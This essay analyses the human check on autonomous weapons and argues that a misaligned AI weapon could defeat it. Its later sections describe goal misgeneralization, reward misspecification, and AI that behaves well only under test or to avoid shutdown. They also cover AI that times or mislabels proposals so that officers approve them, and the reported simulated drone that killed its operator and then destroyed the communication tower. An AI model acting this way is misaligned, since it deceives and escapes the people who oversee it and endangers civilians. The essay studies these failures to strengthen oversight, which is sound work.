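# Human oversight of lethal force as a safeguard against misaligned AI

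## The argument for taking people out of decisions to kill

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and engineers have debated since the early 2010s whether armed forces should use such weapons, and under what limits. Much of the dispute is about the human check, meaning a person's power to approve, veto or halt a machine's use of force. Critics of the check often argue that if a machine kills fewer people wrongly than soldiers do, waiting for a person's approval means more people die. This is the performance argument, which treats the machine as a tool whose only possible fault is inaccuracy. AI safety researchers raise a different worry, that a machine capable enough to choose whom to attack may not pursue the goals of its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts (for a missile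 battery, the commander and, behind the commander, the state). In that case, the human check guards against the machine pursuing goals of its own as well as against its mistakes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human oversight by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch gave the usual definitions in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

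DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, quotes these definitions in *The End of the Loop* but urges the US Department of Defense to stop using them. DiNapoli objects that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside piloted fighters. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot's role to calling plays for a team. Some would say this pilot is on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also points out that being in the loop implies no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so an operator who approves every attack without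 reviewing it would still count as in the loop.

DiNapoli would replace it with meaningful human control. The term usually refers to a proposed standard that requires people to keep informed, effective control over each use of force, which takes more than formal approval. His version lets people establish that control in several ways and at several stages, from the design of the software to its use in the field.

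Governments have not even agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains. Around 130 countries have in some form backed a binding treaty on these weapons, but not the United States, Russia or Israel.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

Most of the autonomy used in Ukraine covers only the last stretch of an attack. A person picks the target, the drone locks on, and software steers it the rest of the way even if the radio link fails. Drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that such guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CSIS also found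 no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets by itself. Two reports from the summer of 2026 cast doubt on the second finding.

A report appeared on 10 June that Ukraine had sent out ten drones to find and attack targets without a human in the loop. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, in an interview with *New Scientist*, and the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24 relayed the details in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. He said a team launched the quadcopters about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in what he called Terminator mode. They flew to a set area and searched it with onboard AI, set to destroy whatever they found there. Nobody had a video feed or a radio link to them. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, by his account, a couple of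 dead soldiers and one wrecked truck.

This claim comes from the manufacturer, and the German broadcaster ntv presented it that way in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). Neither Kokhanovskyy nor the army has released footage. He inferred the kills from bodies and wreckage in a sector where a counter-offensive was under way, so other weapons may have killed the soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, lends the claim some support, though he too belongs to one side of the war. He told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Some retellings, including Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, omit how long ago the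 test took place, which makes it look like a new practice. According to Channel 24, Ukraine never repeated the test, because the country's rules require a person to make the final decision to strike.

The other report concerns a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot was steering it. The *New York Times* published their findings in August, and *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the article, gives their reasons. The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers that held terrain images and code specifying the kinds of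 object to attack.

Nvidia has confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs are its own. But those photographs show two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials and experts conclude that this drone chose its own aim point, and Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, agrees. She calls the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

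Even on the investigators' account, people had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there, probably a propane tank. Whether this puts a human out of the loop depends on where one draws the loop, as DiNapoli would predict. The three died because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, not because the software chose a bad target.

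On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, The Korea Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The officials preparing the command expect to have it in place by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders were still setting deadlines. Creating the command would not by itself remove anyone from a decision to fire. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

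Human Rights Watch had already objected earlier in the year, when Hegseth described a smaller version of the command to Congress. Verity Coyle, a deputy director at Human Rights Watch, called for a binding treaty and warned against a "sole focus on achieving maximum lethality", Common Dreams reported in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

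### The performance argument, premise by premise

The argument for dropping the human check altogether has four premises. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the first two.

1. People who make lethal decisions in war err, often from fear, fatigue or anger.
2. Machines have none of these states and can make fewer wrongful lethal decisions than people do.
3. A human check on such a machine adds errors and delay of its own.
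4. Of two arrangements, the one that leads to fewer wrongful deaths is better.
5. So, once machines reach that standard, the human check should go.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is a forecast, and there is little evidence for it. The rise in hit rates that CSIS reported measures how often a drone reaches a target that a person has chosen. Premise 2 is about choosing targets, and no army has published error rates for that. No weapon has a record comparable to that of Waymo, the driverless taxi company that Transformer uses as a comparison. Waymo collected data over millions of miles and tested its cars under human supervision before they carried passengers unaided, and then only in carefully mapped places.

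Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons because today's systems are "simply not reliable enough". In the same statement, he said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. His objection is therefore consistent with the performance argument. He denies that machines have met the standard in premise 2, and his objection would no longer apply once they did.

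Premise 3 is easy to pass over, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If machines err less than people and a person's review does no harm, an army can have both the better machine and the review. What officers say against the review is mostly that it is slow. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who in 2020 urged the US Senate to accept humans on the loop in place of humans in it, so that forces could decide "at the speed of relevance". By 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was still possible. In early 2026 US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, with help from AI, as Homeland Security News Wire recounts. That is one target every 86 seconds or so. (Many officers can review targets at the same time, so the figure does not show that review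 was impossible, only that it was expensive.)

An invented example shows how the premises work together. A missile battery defends a city for a year, during which 1,000 attack drones enter its zone, along with 200 aircraft that it must not shoot down. Each aircraft carries four people, and each drone that gets through kills one person on average. The army compares a crew that decides alone, a machine that needs a person's approval for every shot, and the same machine firing without approval.

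| Arrangement | Aircraft shot down by mistake | Deaths aboard | Drones let through | Deaths in the city | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew decides alone | 6 (3%) | 24 | 80 (8%) | 80 | 104 |
| Machine proposes, person approves | 1 (0.5%) | 4 | 50 (5%) | 50 | 54 |
| Machine alone | 2 (1%) | 8 | 20 (2%) | 20 | 28 |

The person who approves the shots saves four lives by vetoing one of the machine's two mistaken shots. But that person also hesitates and sometimes refuses a correct shot, which lets 30 more drones reach the city. On balance, keeping the check leads to 26 more deaths a year, so anyone who accepts premise 4 has to conclude that the check should be removed.

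The result depends on which deaths are counted. A person with a veto can stop a wrongful shot but cannot cause one, so if the army counts only the people its own battery kills by mistake, the human check does better, with four deaths instead of eight. The machine alone does better only because the table also includes people who die when the battery does not fire. Counting them seems fair in air defence, since their deaths matter just as much and the battery was there to protect them. Air defence is also where the rule requiring human approval is likely to come under real pressure. Kokhanovskyy now builds interceptors against Russian attack drones, and Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm each interception.

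The comparison is much less favourable to the machine in an attack on, say, a parked vehicle in a town. The vehicle may still be there in ten minutes, and a minute's delay seldom leads to thirty deaths. Even for the battery, the result depends on how much harm the delay does. If the approvals had let through three extra drones instead of thirty, the check would have saved a life on balance. The performance argument is strongest where seconds matter and holding fire is deadly, and its defenders cannot assume the same result for every other use of force.

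The table also presents the machine's two mistaken shots as accidents, caused by a poor radar return or an odd flight path. An AI system is misaligned if it at least sometimes pursues goals that its principal does not intend. Such a system may identify every aircraft correctly and still fire on the wrong one, or hold its fire, because doing so serves one of those goals.

Misalignment puts premise 2 in question. The army got its figure of 1 per cent from trials or past engagements and uses it as a forecast for next year. The forecast is sound if the machine will keep trying to defend the city in new situations. If the machine is misaligned, its record may be as good as the table shows, but the army still does not know how many people the machine will kill.

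## The assumption that the machine serves its commander

The army's forecast for the missile battery assumes fidelity, meaning that the machine pursues its commander's goals and fails only through inaccuracy. Writers on autonomous weapons seldom state this assumption. It is easier to examine as four separate claims.

1. The machine's objective is the same as its principal's.
2. Its errors do not depend on whether anyone is watching.
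3. Its errors do not depend on how much is at stake.
4. It does nothing to influence the human check.

### What each claim contributes

The battery's two mistaken shots are accidents because the machine shares its commander's objective. If the machine aims to spare aircraft but sometimes mistakes one for a drone, better sensors and more training data will reduce its mistakes, and each improvement will make the city safer. If its objective differs, greater skill no longer brings safety, because a machine that can identify every aircraft can also pick out the one whose destruction serves some other goal.

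The army measured the machine's error rate while people were watching, either on a test range or with an officer approving each shot. If it accepts the performance argument, it then removes the officer and assumes the same error rate will hold for unsupervised firing. That is true only if the machine behaves the same way in both settings. Sometimes the rate doesn't hold because test ranges have clear skies and few surprises, and engineers respond by making the trials more realistic. This doesn't solve the problem if the machine behaves well because it has recognised that it is in a trial.

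The army uses the machine's error rate to estimate deaths, multiplying the expected number of mistakes by the average number of people aboard an aircraft. This works as long as the mistakes occur more or less at random. But suppose the machine makes one mistake in ten years and hits the aircraft carrying the country's government. Its very low error rate would be almost useless for estimating the harm.

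The last claim supports the figures on the human check itself, which are the lives the officer saves by vetoing proposals and loses by hesitating. Both figures depend on the machine having reported what it detected, early enough for the officer to judge. A machine that left the officer three seconds to decide, or gave doubtful targets high confidence scores, would make the officer slower and less useful. The army would then conclude that the check was worth little, even though the machine had caused the poor results.

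Any of these claims can be false on its own. A machine might share the army's aim of defending the city and still time its proposals so that the officer approves them without scrutiny, because fewer refusals mean fewer drones over the city.

### What the defenders of autonomous weapons assume

Arkin starts *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) with how soldiers behave, citing a US Army survey of troops who served in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

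Arkin expects robots to do better for six reasons. The first is that they "do not need to have self-preservation as a foremost drive, if at all". A robot can therefore hold its fire when it is unsure what it has found, and a commander can sacrifice it. He also expects robots to have better sensors, process information faster, and act without fear or anger. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, robots serving beside soldiers could watch them and report their violations.

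Designers do not have to give a machine a drive for self-preservation, but it might develop one anyway. A machine pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying in operation, so a capable one might avoid destruction or shutdown even without a fear of death.

Arkin comes closest to stating the assumption of fidelity when he lists the reasons people kill civilians in war. He takes twelve from the writer Hugo Slim, including revenge, profit and lust for power, and calls these forms of thinking "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts and likely are to remain so". That is plausible for revenge, but the list also includes killing civilians to help win the war and killing people who might take up arms later. A machine could arrive at either reason by calculation alone if its objective were victory and its constraints had gaps.

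In addition to good objectives, he relies on a program designed by his laboratory, called an ethical governor, which is supposed to block any lethal action that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Communications of the ACM describes the governor as software that evaluates the situation and applies a form of logic to it, alongside a "responsibility advisor". Such a program could stop a misaligned robot from attacking a hospital, provided that it did not depend on the robot to identify the building. It would be much less use against a robot that chose among lawful targets for reasons of its own, or let a drone through by not firing, because it only blocks unlawful attacks.

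In a separate chapter on military robots, Arkin writes that autonomy, to a roboticist, means handing decisions to "a machine that has been pre-programmed by a human". This makes the first of the four claims nearly true by definition, because the objective is whatever the programmer wrote down. The description fit much of robotics at the time. Many of these systems are now trained on data, and a trained system may have no line of code that states its objective, so engineers infer it from how the system behaves.

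Simpson and Müller (2015), philosophers who defend autonomous weapons on grounds of fairness, argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that total deaths are the wrong measure. In an example they borrow, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk fivefold for a million people. The second policy saves more lives but is still objectionable, because the million bear a greater danger for the benefit of others.

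They therefore require that a force with robots pose less risk to the enemy's non-combatants than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. Robots that meet both conditions may still kill non-combatants, say one for every 100 combatants, and there may be no one to blame.

They compare such deaths to the failures of ordinary engineered products. A sound bridge may collapse in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and a malaria drug may deserve its licence even if it gives one patient in a thousand hallucinations. Both comparisons assume, without stating it, that failures do not depend on whether anyone is watching or how much is at stake. The flood is no more likely to come when the bridge is full, and the side effect is as likely to appear during the drug's trial as after it.

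In the robots they have in mind, "the ends are non-revisable and have been set by the programmers". They offer this as a conjecture about where the makers' responsibility stops, and add that their argument does not depend on it, since they need only show that some possible robots have so little autonomy. That is enough to show that some robots would be permissible, but a regulator has to find out whether the robot awaiting a licence is one of them. Fixed ends also do not help if they are the wrong ends, as they would be if training had produced an objective that matched the intended one in every trial but not outside the trials.

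Misalignment does not refute Simpson and Müller's principle. The risk to non-combatants includes every unjust death, whatever the cause, so a misaligned robot that killed more non-combatants would fail the first condition. But beyond recommending "thorough testing and inspection", they offer no way to estimate that risk. Their treatment of the risk to soldiers is harder to defend. They assume that a country that sends robots eliminates the danger to its own soldiers, because those soldiers no longer go to the front. A misaligned weapon might endanger these same soldiers, and the calculation omits that risk.

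Simpson and Müller do mention a machine with its own reasons, quoting a 2007 example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The AI had reasons, though none that could justify the act. Sparrow asked who should stand trial, and Simpson and Müller answer that those who deploy such a weapon are responsible, much as a warlord is responsible for what his child soldiers do. Both sides are arguing about whom to blame afterwards, and Simpson and Müller do not discuss how an officer might have stopped the aircraft.

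*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, sets an even lower standard. It argues that states are obliged to use autonomous weapons once these match the average performance of human-supervised systems in obeying the laws of war. A weapon could match that average for years and still have an objective quite different from its commander's.

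Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, write about "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They want "rigorous, fair testing–not speculation" to settle whether these systems outperform human experts in simulated battles, and the standard they set is to "be better than the best". They consider it unrealistic to keep a person in the loop because the pace of operations would overwhelm that person and lead to risky shortcuts.

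Hill and Gerras discuss disloyalty as a fault in soldiers. They expect authoritarian governments to want these systems partly to reduce their dependence on troops, who may one day turn on the regime. This reasoning works only if the machine's objective is the same as the regime's. Hill and Gerras mention the Titans, *Westworld* and *Terminator* as examples of creations that turn on their makers, and suggest that advanced AI touches "some primal human fears", though such fears could still be correct. They take the danger seriously enough to want arms control to stop the spread of systems "with no safety controls", but they do not specify those controls.

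They write that people find it easy to judge an intelligence below their own but that "looking up is much more difficult", which counts against their own method. Examiners far less capable than the machine could still count its hits and misses in a simulated battle, but they would have more trouble telling whether it would behave the same way in a real one.

### What the defenders of human control assume

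Opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly objected that the machine is not human, rather than that it might be disloyal. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique rests on this fact. Some critics hold that whoever decides to kill must be able to suffer for it and to risk being sacrificed. Others predict that machines will never comply with the law because they lack understanding and compassion. Heller rejects critiques of this kind. A machine with all these defects could still be perfectly obedient. On the first view its killing would still be wrong, and on the second it would break the law because it lacked the ability to comply.

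Anthropic refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a court case with the Pentagon. Its objection is also mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that without proper oversight these weapons could not be trusted to show "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day", and that they need guardrails that do not yet exist.

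Guardrails and oversight could both include protection against a model with goals of its own. But Amodei does not mention that danger, and he allows that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His statement is short and was made in a contract dispute, so the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes and better evidence of which objection the company thought would persuade the public.

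### What the rules cover

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The 2012 version listed possible causes of weapon failure, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduced parts of that list. The causes included human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list was open-ended but did not mention a machine's own goals.

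The main danger the directive addresses is the "unintended engagement", which the Pentagon defined in 2012 as a use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not intend as targets. The definition applies regardless of cause, so it would cover a battery that shot down an airliner because of a radar fault and a misaligned battery that did so on purpose. If the misaligned battery deliberately let a drone through, the definition would not apply, because it covers only uses of force.

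The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the updated directive, adds several safeguards. Designers must protect weapons against tampering and against interference by "unauthorized parties". This guards against an outsider taking control, but it doesn't help if training has given the weapon a goal that nobody intended. A weapon must also act within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, or else break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. This rule is sensible for a weapon that serves its commander, but it relies on the weapon to detect and report that it is about to exceed its limits, and a misaligned weapon might do neither.

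The power to switch a weapon off is more useful. The department's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requirement also applies whatever the cause of the behavior, so a commander need not prove that a weapon has the wrong goal before deactivating it. But the weapon must already have shown unintended behavior, and one that behaved well until the decisive moment would give no grounds for deactivation before then. The provision also rests on the assumption that the weapon will not interfere with the switch or with what the operator sees. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", but much of that feedback would come from the weapon itself.

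The Pentagon's approval rules give some weight to human supervision. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The rules exempt certain defensive weapons, such as a system that shoots down missiles in a sudden or massed attack on a base, but only while an operator supervises them. Substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms also require new approval, which might stop a retrained system whose objective had shifted if the reviewers recognised the shift.

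The directive's statement of policy does not mention a machine whose goals differ from its commander's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum is dated 5 June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the deadline was 3 September. The update had apparently not been issued when the Washington Examiner published *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece, that week.

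Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the purpose of the update as ensuring that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Taken literally, this requires weapons to be loyal, and it could give the Pentagon a reason to write rules about weapons with goals that diverge from their commanders'. It could equally mean that no officer or contractor may release a weapon without authority. Outside advice has dealt with definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July, proposes tightening the existing definitions. CSIS wants them to cover the whole chain from finding a target to striking it.

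Another Pentagon document, the US military's doctrine on choosing targets, goes further towards removing people. The military revised it in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg obtained the text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The objections it acknowledges are "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

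The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the participating governments adopted eleven guiding principles, which cover hacking, false data, terrorists acquiring the weapons, and proliferation, all threats that come from other people. One principle also advises against anthropomorphising the technology, which is good advice if it stops delegates from treating a missile as a moral agent. But it should not discourage them from asking whether a system's learned objective is the one its makers intended, since that question is about behaviour and requires no view about minds. At the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, governments are to decide what should follow from the talks.

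### Those who do raise divergent goals

Anthony Aguirre belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on lethal weapons that select people as targets. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he mostly discusses dangers other than misalignment, above all cheap drones as weapons of mass destruction and wars that start by accident. He calculates that even a 10 per cent rise in the probability of a major nuclear war would add between about 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths, far more than the number of lives armies could save by replacing soldiers with machines. This argument does not depend on whether the machines obey their commanders.

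In a shorter passage he does question whether the machines will serve their commanders. Developers, users and funders tend to believe that AI will "by default do what we want it to do", as most engineered products do, and he considers this belief one of the most dangerous things about advanced AI. He writes that early autonomous weapons may be dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. If he is right, a falling error rate does not show that the human check has become unnecessary.

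Aguirre also sees a dilemma about illegal orders. If a weapon can refuse one, armies risk "incorrigible and intransigent intelligent weapons systems". If it cannot, they lose the protection provided today by soldiers who can refuse. When autonomous weapons fight one another, each side wants its own to be predictable to itself but unpredictable to the enemy, and these aims conflict. An officer used to surprising tactics will also find it harder to notice when a weapon's surprising behavior has nothing to do with winning the battle.

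Heather Roff approached the problem from military planning in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014). Commanders decide what an attack is meant to achieve, and armies derive their targets from those objectives. Roff argued that a weapon able to choose its own targets in this full sense would have to take over part of that planning. It could then depart from its commander's purpose by ranking the objectives differently, without rebelling.

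The clearest proposal comes from Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology on a nine-point scale, from basic principles to a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey think the scale suits hardware better than AI, and propose adding five gates that an AI system must pass before deployment. The first is alignment, which they define as the system's objectives, behaviour and outputs agreeing with what its commanders intend. They warn that a misaligned AI can be "not just a neutral tool failure but an active liability".

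They assess reliability at a separate gate, called justified confidence, where decision-makers ask, for instance, whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable for the mission. A system could pass that gate and fail on alignment, in which case commanders should not deploy it, however few mistakes it makes. No version of the performance argument accounts for a system that is reliable but misaligned.

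Browne and Bailey consider the alignment gate only for narrow systems that work under human supervision, and they admit that complete assurance is "arguably impossible". A system would pass if it broke none of its constraints in a large number of test scenarios, which again assumes that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. They also treat very different faults as misalignment, including a language model that invents facts, an intelligence program that inherits a bias from its data and a munition that searches for targets outside its authorisation, although the first two may be no more than errors.

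## Inaccuracy, misdirected goals and disloyalty compared

Browne and Bailey use the single term "misalignment" for several faults that an army needs to distinguish, because fixing one can leave another in place or make it worse. Random and systematic errors are kinds of inaccuracy. A badly specified objective or a goal learned wrongly in training can misdirect even an accurate weapon. A weapon that also hides its divergent goal comes closest to what soldiers would call disloyal.

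### One ambulance, five causes

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy supply trucks behind the enemy's front, and the drone destroys an ambulance. Before each strike, the drone sends an officer a picture of the target with a label and a confidence score, and it fires unless the officer refuses within ten seconds.

Dust may have hidden the ambulance's red cross in the single frame that the software used. This would be a random error. Such errors depend on chance conditions, so they occur at a fairly steady rate but without any pattern. A second pass would probably have produced the right label. Better cameras and software that compares several frames make these errors rarer.

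A systematic error recurs whenever a particular condition holds. If the training pictures showed only white ambulances and this enemy paints its own green, the software will label every green ambulance a truck, on every drone that runs it. Wood (2023) describes a real failure of this type in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The code apparently could not handle the change of date. Flying six aircraft gave no protection, because all six had the same fault.

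In both cases the drone mistakes the ambulance for a truck. It could also identify the ambulance correctly and attack it anyway. To train the drone's software, engineers write a scoring function, and training adjusts the software towards whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose they award one point for each enemy vehicle destroyed and deduct ten for each civilian vehicle. The enemy army's ambulances are not civilian, although the law of war protects them, so destroying one earns a point. The drone labels its picture "ambulance" and fires if nobody objects. It is following its objective exactly, but the engineers specified that objective badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with the same fault. Researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers, and the systems became better at convincing people that the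 answers were correct without giving more correct answers.

Correcting the score may not be enough. The engineers might now deduct points for every protected vehicle the drone attacks, but train it only on convoys made up of trucks and ambulances that drive alone. Attacking trucks and attacking convoys would then earn the same points, so training could produce either goal. If the drone learned to attack convoys, it would attack an ambulance that later joined one for safety. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines this failure as one in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

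The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still got through the level skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the old location. Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in a program trained to play a simple game, where it collects apples while monsters chase it and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, often because the program had destroyed them, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Programs trained on games of 100 steps did not have this fault. Military trials are also much shorter than wars, and a drone that destroys most of the trucks on a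 road changes the mix of vehicles that remain.

Competence makes this failure worse. In another of their experiments, a simulated agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The researchers then turned its camera image upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map, which did no harm. When they instead paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot and scored well below a program that moved at random. It kept following the bot even though the data it received included its falling score.

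Concealment also requires the machine to have some working model of its own situation, including the fact that people will retrain it or switch it off if they see it misbehave. Shah and colleagues compare two very capable systems, one that does its task as intended and another that has an unwanted goal and behaves well only to avoid being shut down. Both behave identically throughout training, so a score based on behaviour cannot favour the honest one. Their example is a program that writes code and has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts its work. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, but once the program understands its overseers well enough, it turns to theft and bribery. Shah and colleagues call such stories implausible in their details but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this sort.

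The drone could have learned an equivalent goal if its training rewarded proposals that officers let through. An ambulance that looks like a truck on the officer's screen gets through as easily as a truck does. The drone therefore sends the one frame in which the cross is out of sight, labels it "truck, 97 per cent", and does so while four other requests are waiting. On the test range, where inspectors compare each picture with the actual vehicle, it never does this. The strike is a strategic error, meaning a harmful act whose timing or concealment depends on what serves the machine's own goal. (Training is not the only possible source of such a goal, since a supplier could also plant one.)

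### Which remedies work

| Failure | What the officer sees | When it recurs | Does more accuracy cure it? | Does a veto help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | A blurred vehicle labelled "truck", with a middling score | At a steady rate, without a pattern | Yes | Often, if the officer looks carefully |
| Systematic error | A clear picture of a green ambulance labelled "truck", with a high score | Whenever the same condition holds, on every drone | Yes, once engineers find the condition | If the officer knows what the enemy's ambulances look like |
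| Badly specified objective | An ambulance, correctly labelled and proposed as a target | Whenever the score rewards it | No | Yes, unless the machine can get round the officer |
| Misgeneralised goal | An ambulance in a convoy, perhaps correctly labelled | Whenever conditions separate the learned goal from the intended one | No | Yes, unless the machine can get round the officer |
| Concealed goal | A convincing truck | When the strike serves the goal and discovery is unlikely | No, and it may make things worse | Only if the officer has information that the drone does not control |

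An army that counts wrongful strikes would record each of these failures as one ambulance destroyed, so it could not tell from its error rate which remedy to use. It would probably try to improve accuracy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and another that scores those results. Better predictions would probably make the system more competent in new conditions, but they would not change how it scores results. A drone whose score rewards attacks on military ambulances would find more ambulances if it had a better camera.

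Telling inaccuracy from a wrong goal is harder in practice than in the table. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that observers see only a system's behaviour and often cannot tell whether its abilities or its goal failed to carry over to new conditions. The drone that attacked the ambulance in the convoy might have mistaken it for a truck, or its choice of target might not have depended on the difference. Engineers can get some help from Shah and colleagues' proposal to count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning makes it do the task well. If the drone's software soon learned to sort photographs of ambulances from those of trucks, recognition was probably not the problem. This check assumes that the software does not sort badly on purpose.

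The veto seems most useful against the two kinds of wrong goal that the machine does not hide. If a drone openly proposes striking an ambulance, the officer can easily refuse. But the refusal lowers the drone's score, and a much-repeated story from the US Air Force illustrates what could happen as a result.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's account of his talk described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, and it earned points for each one. Sometimes it identified a site correctly, but the operator told it not to attack.

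The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying of the drone, "It killed the operator." In his account, the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower through which the operator sent the refusals.

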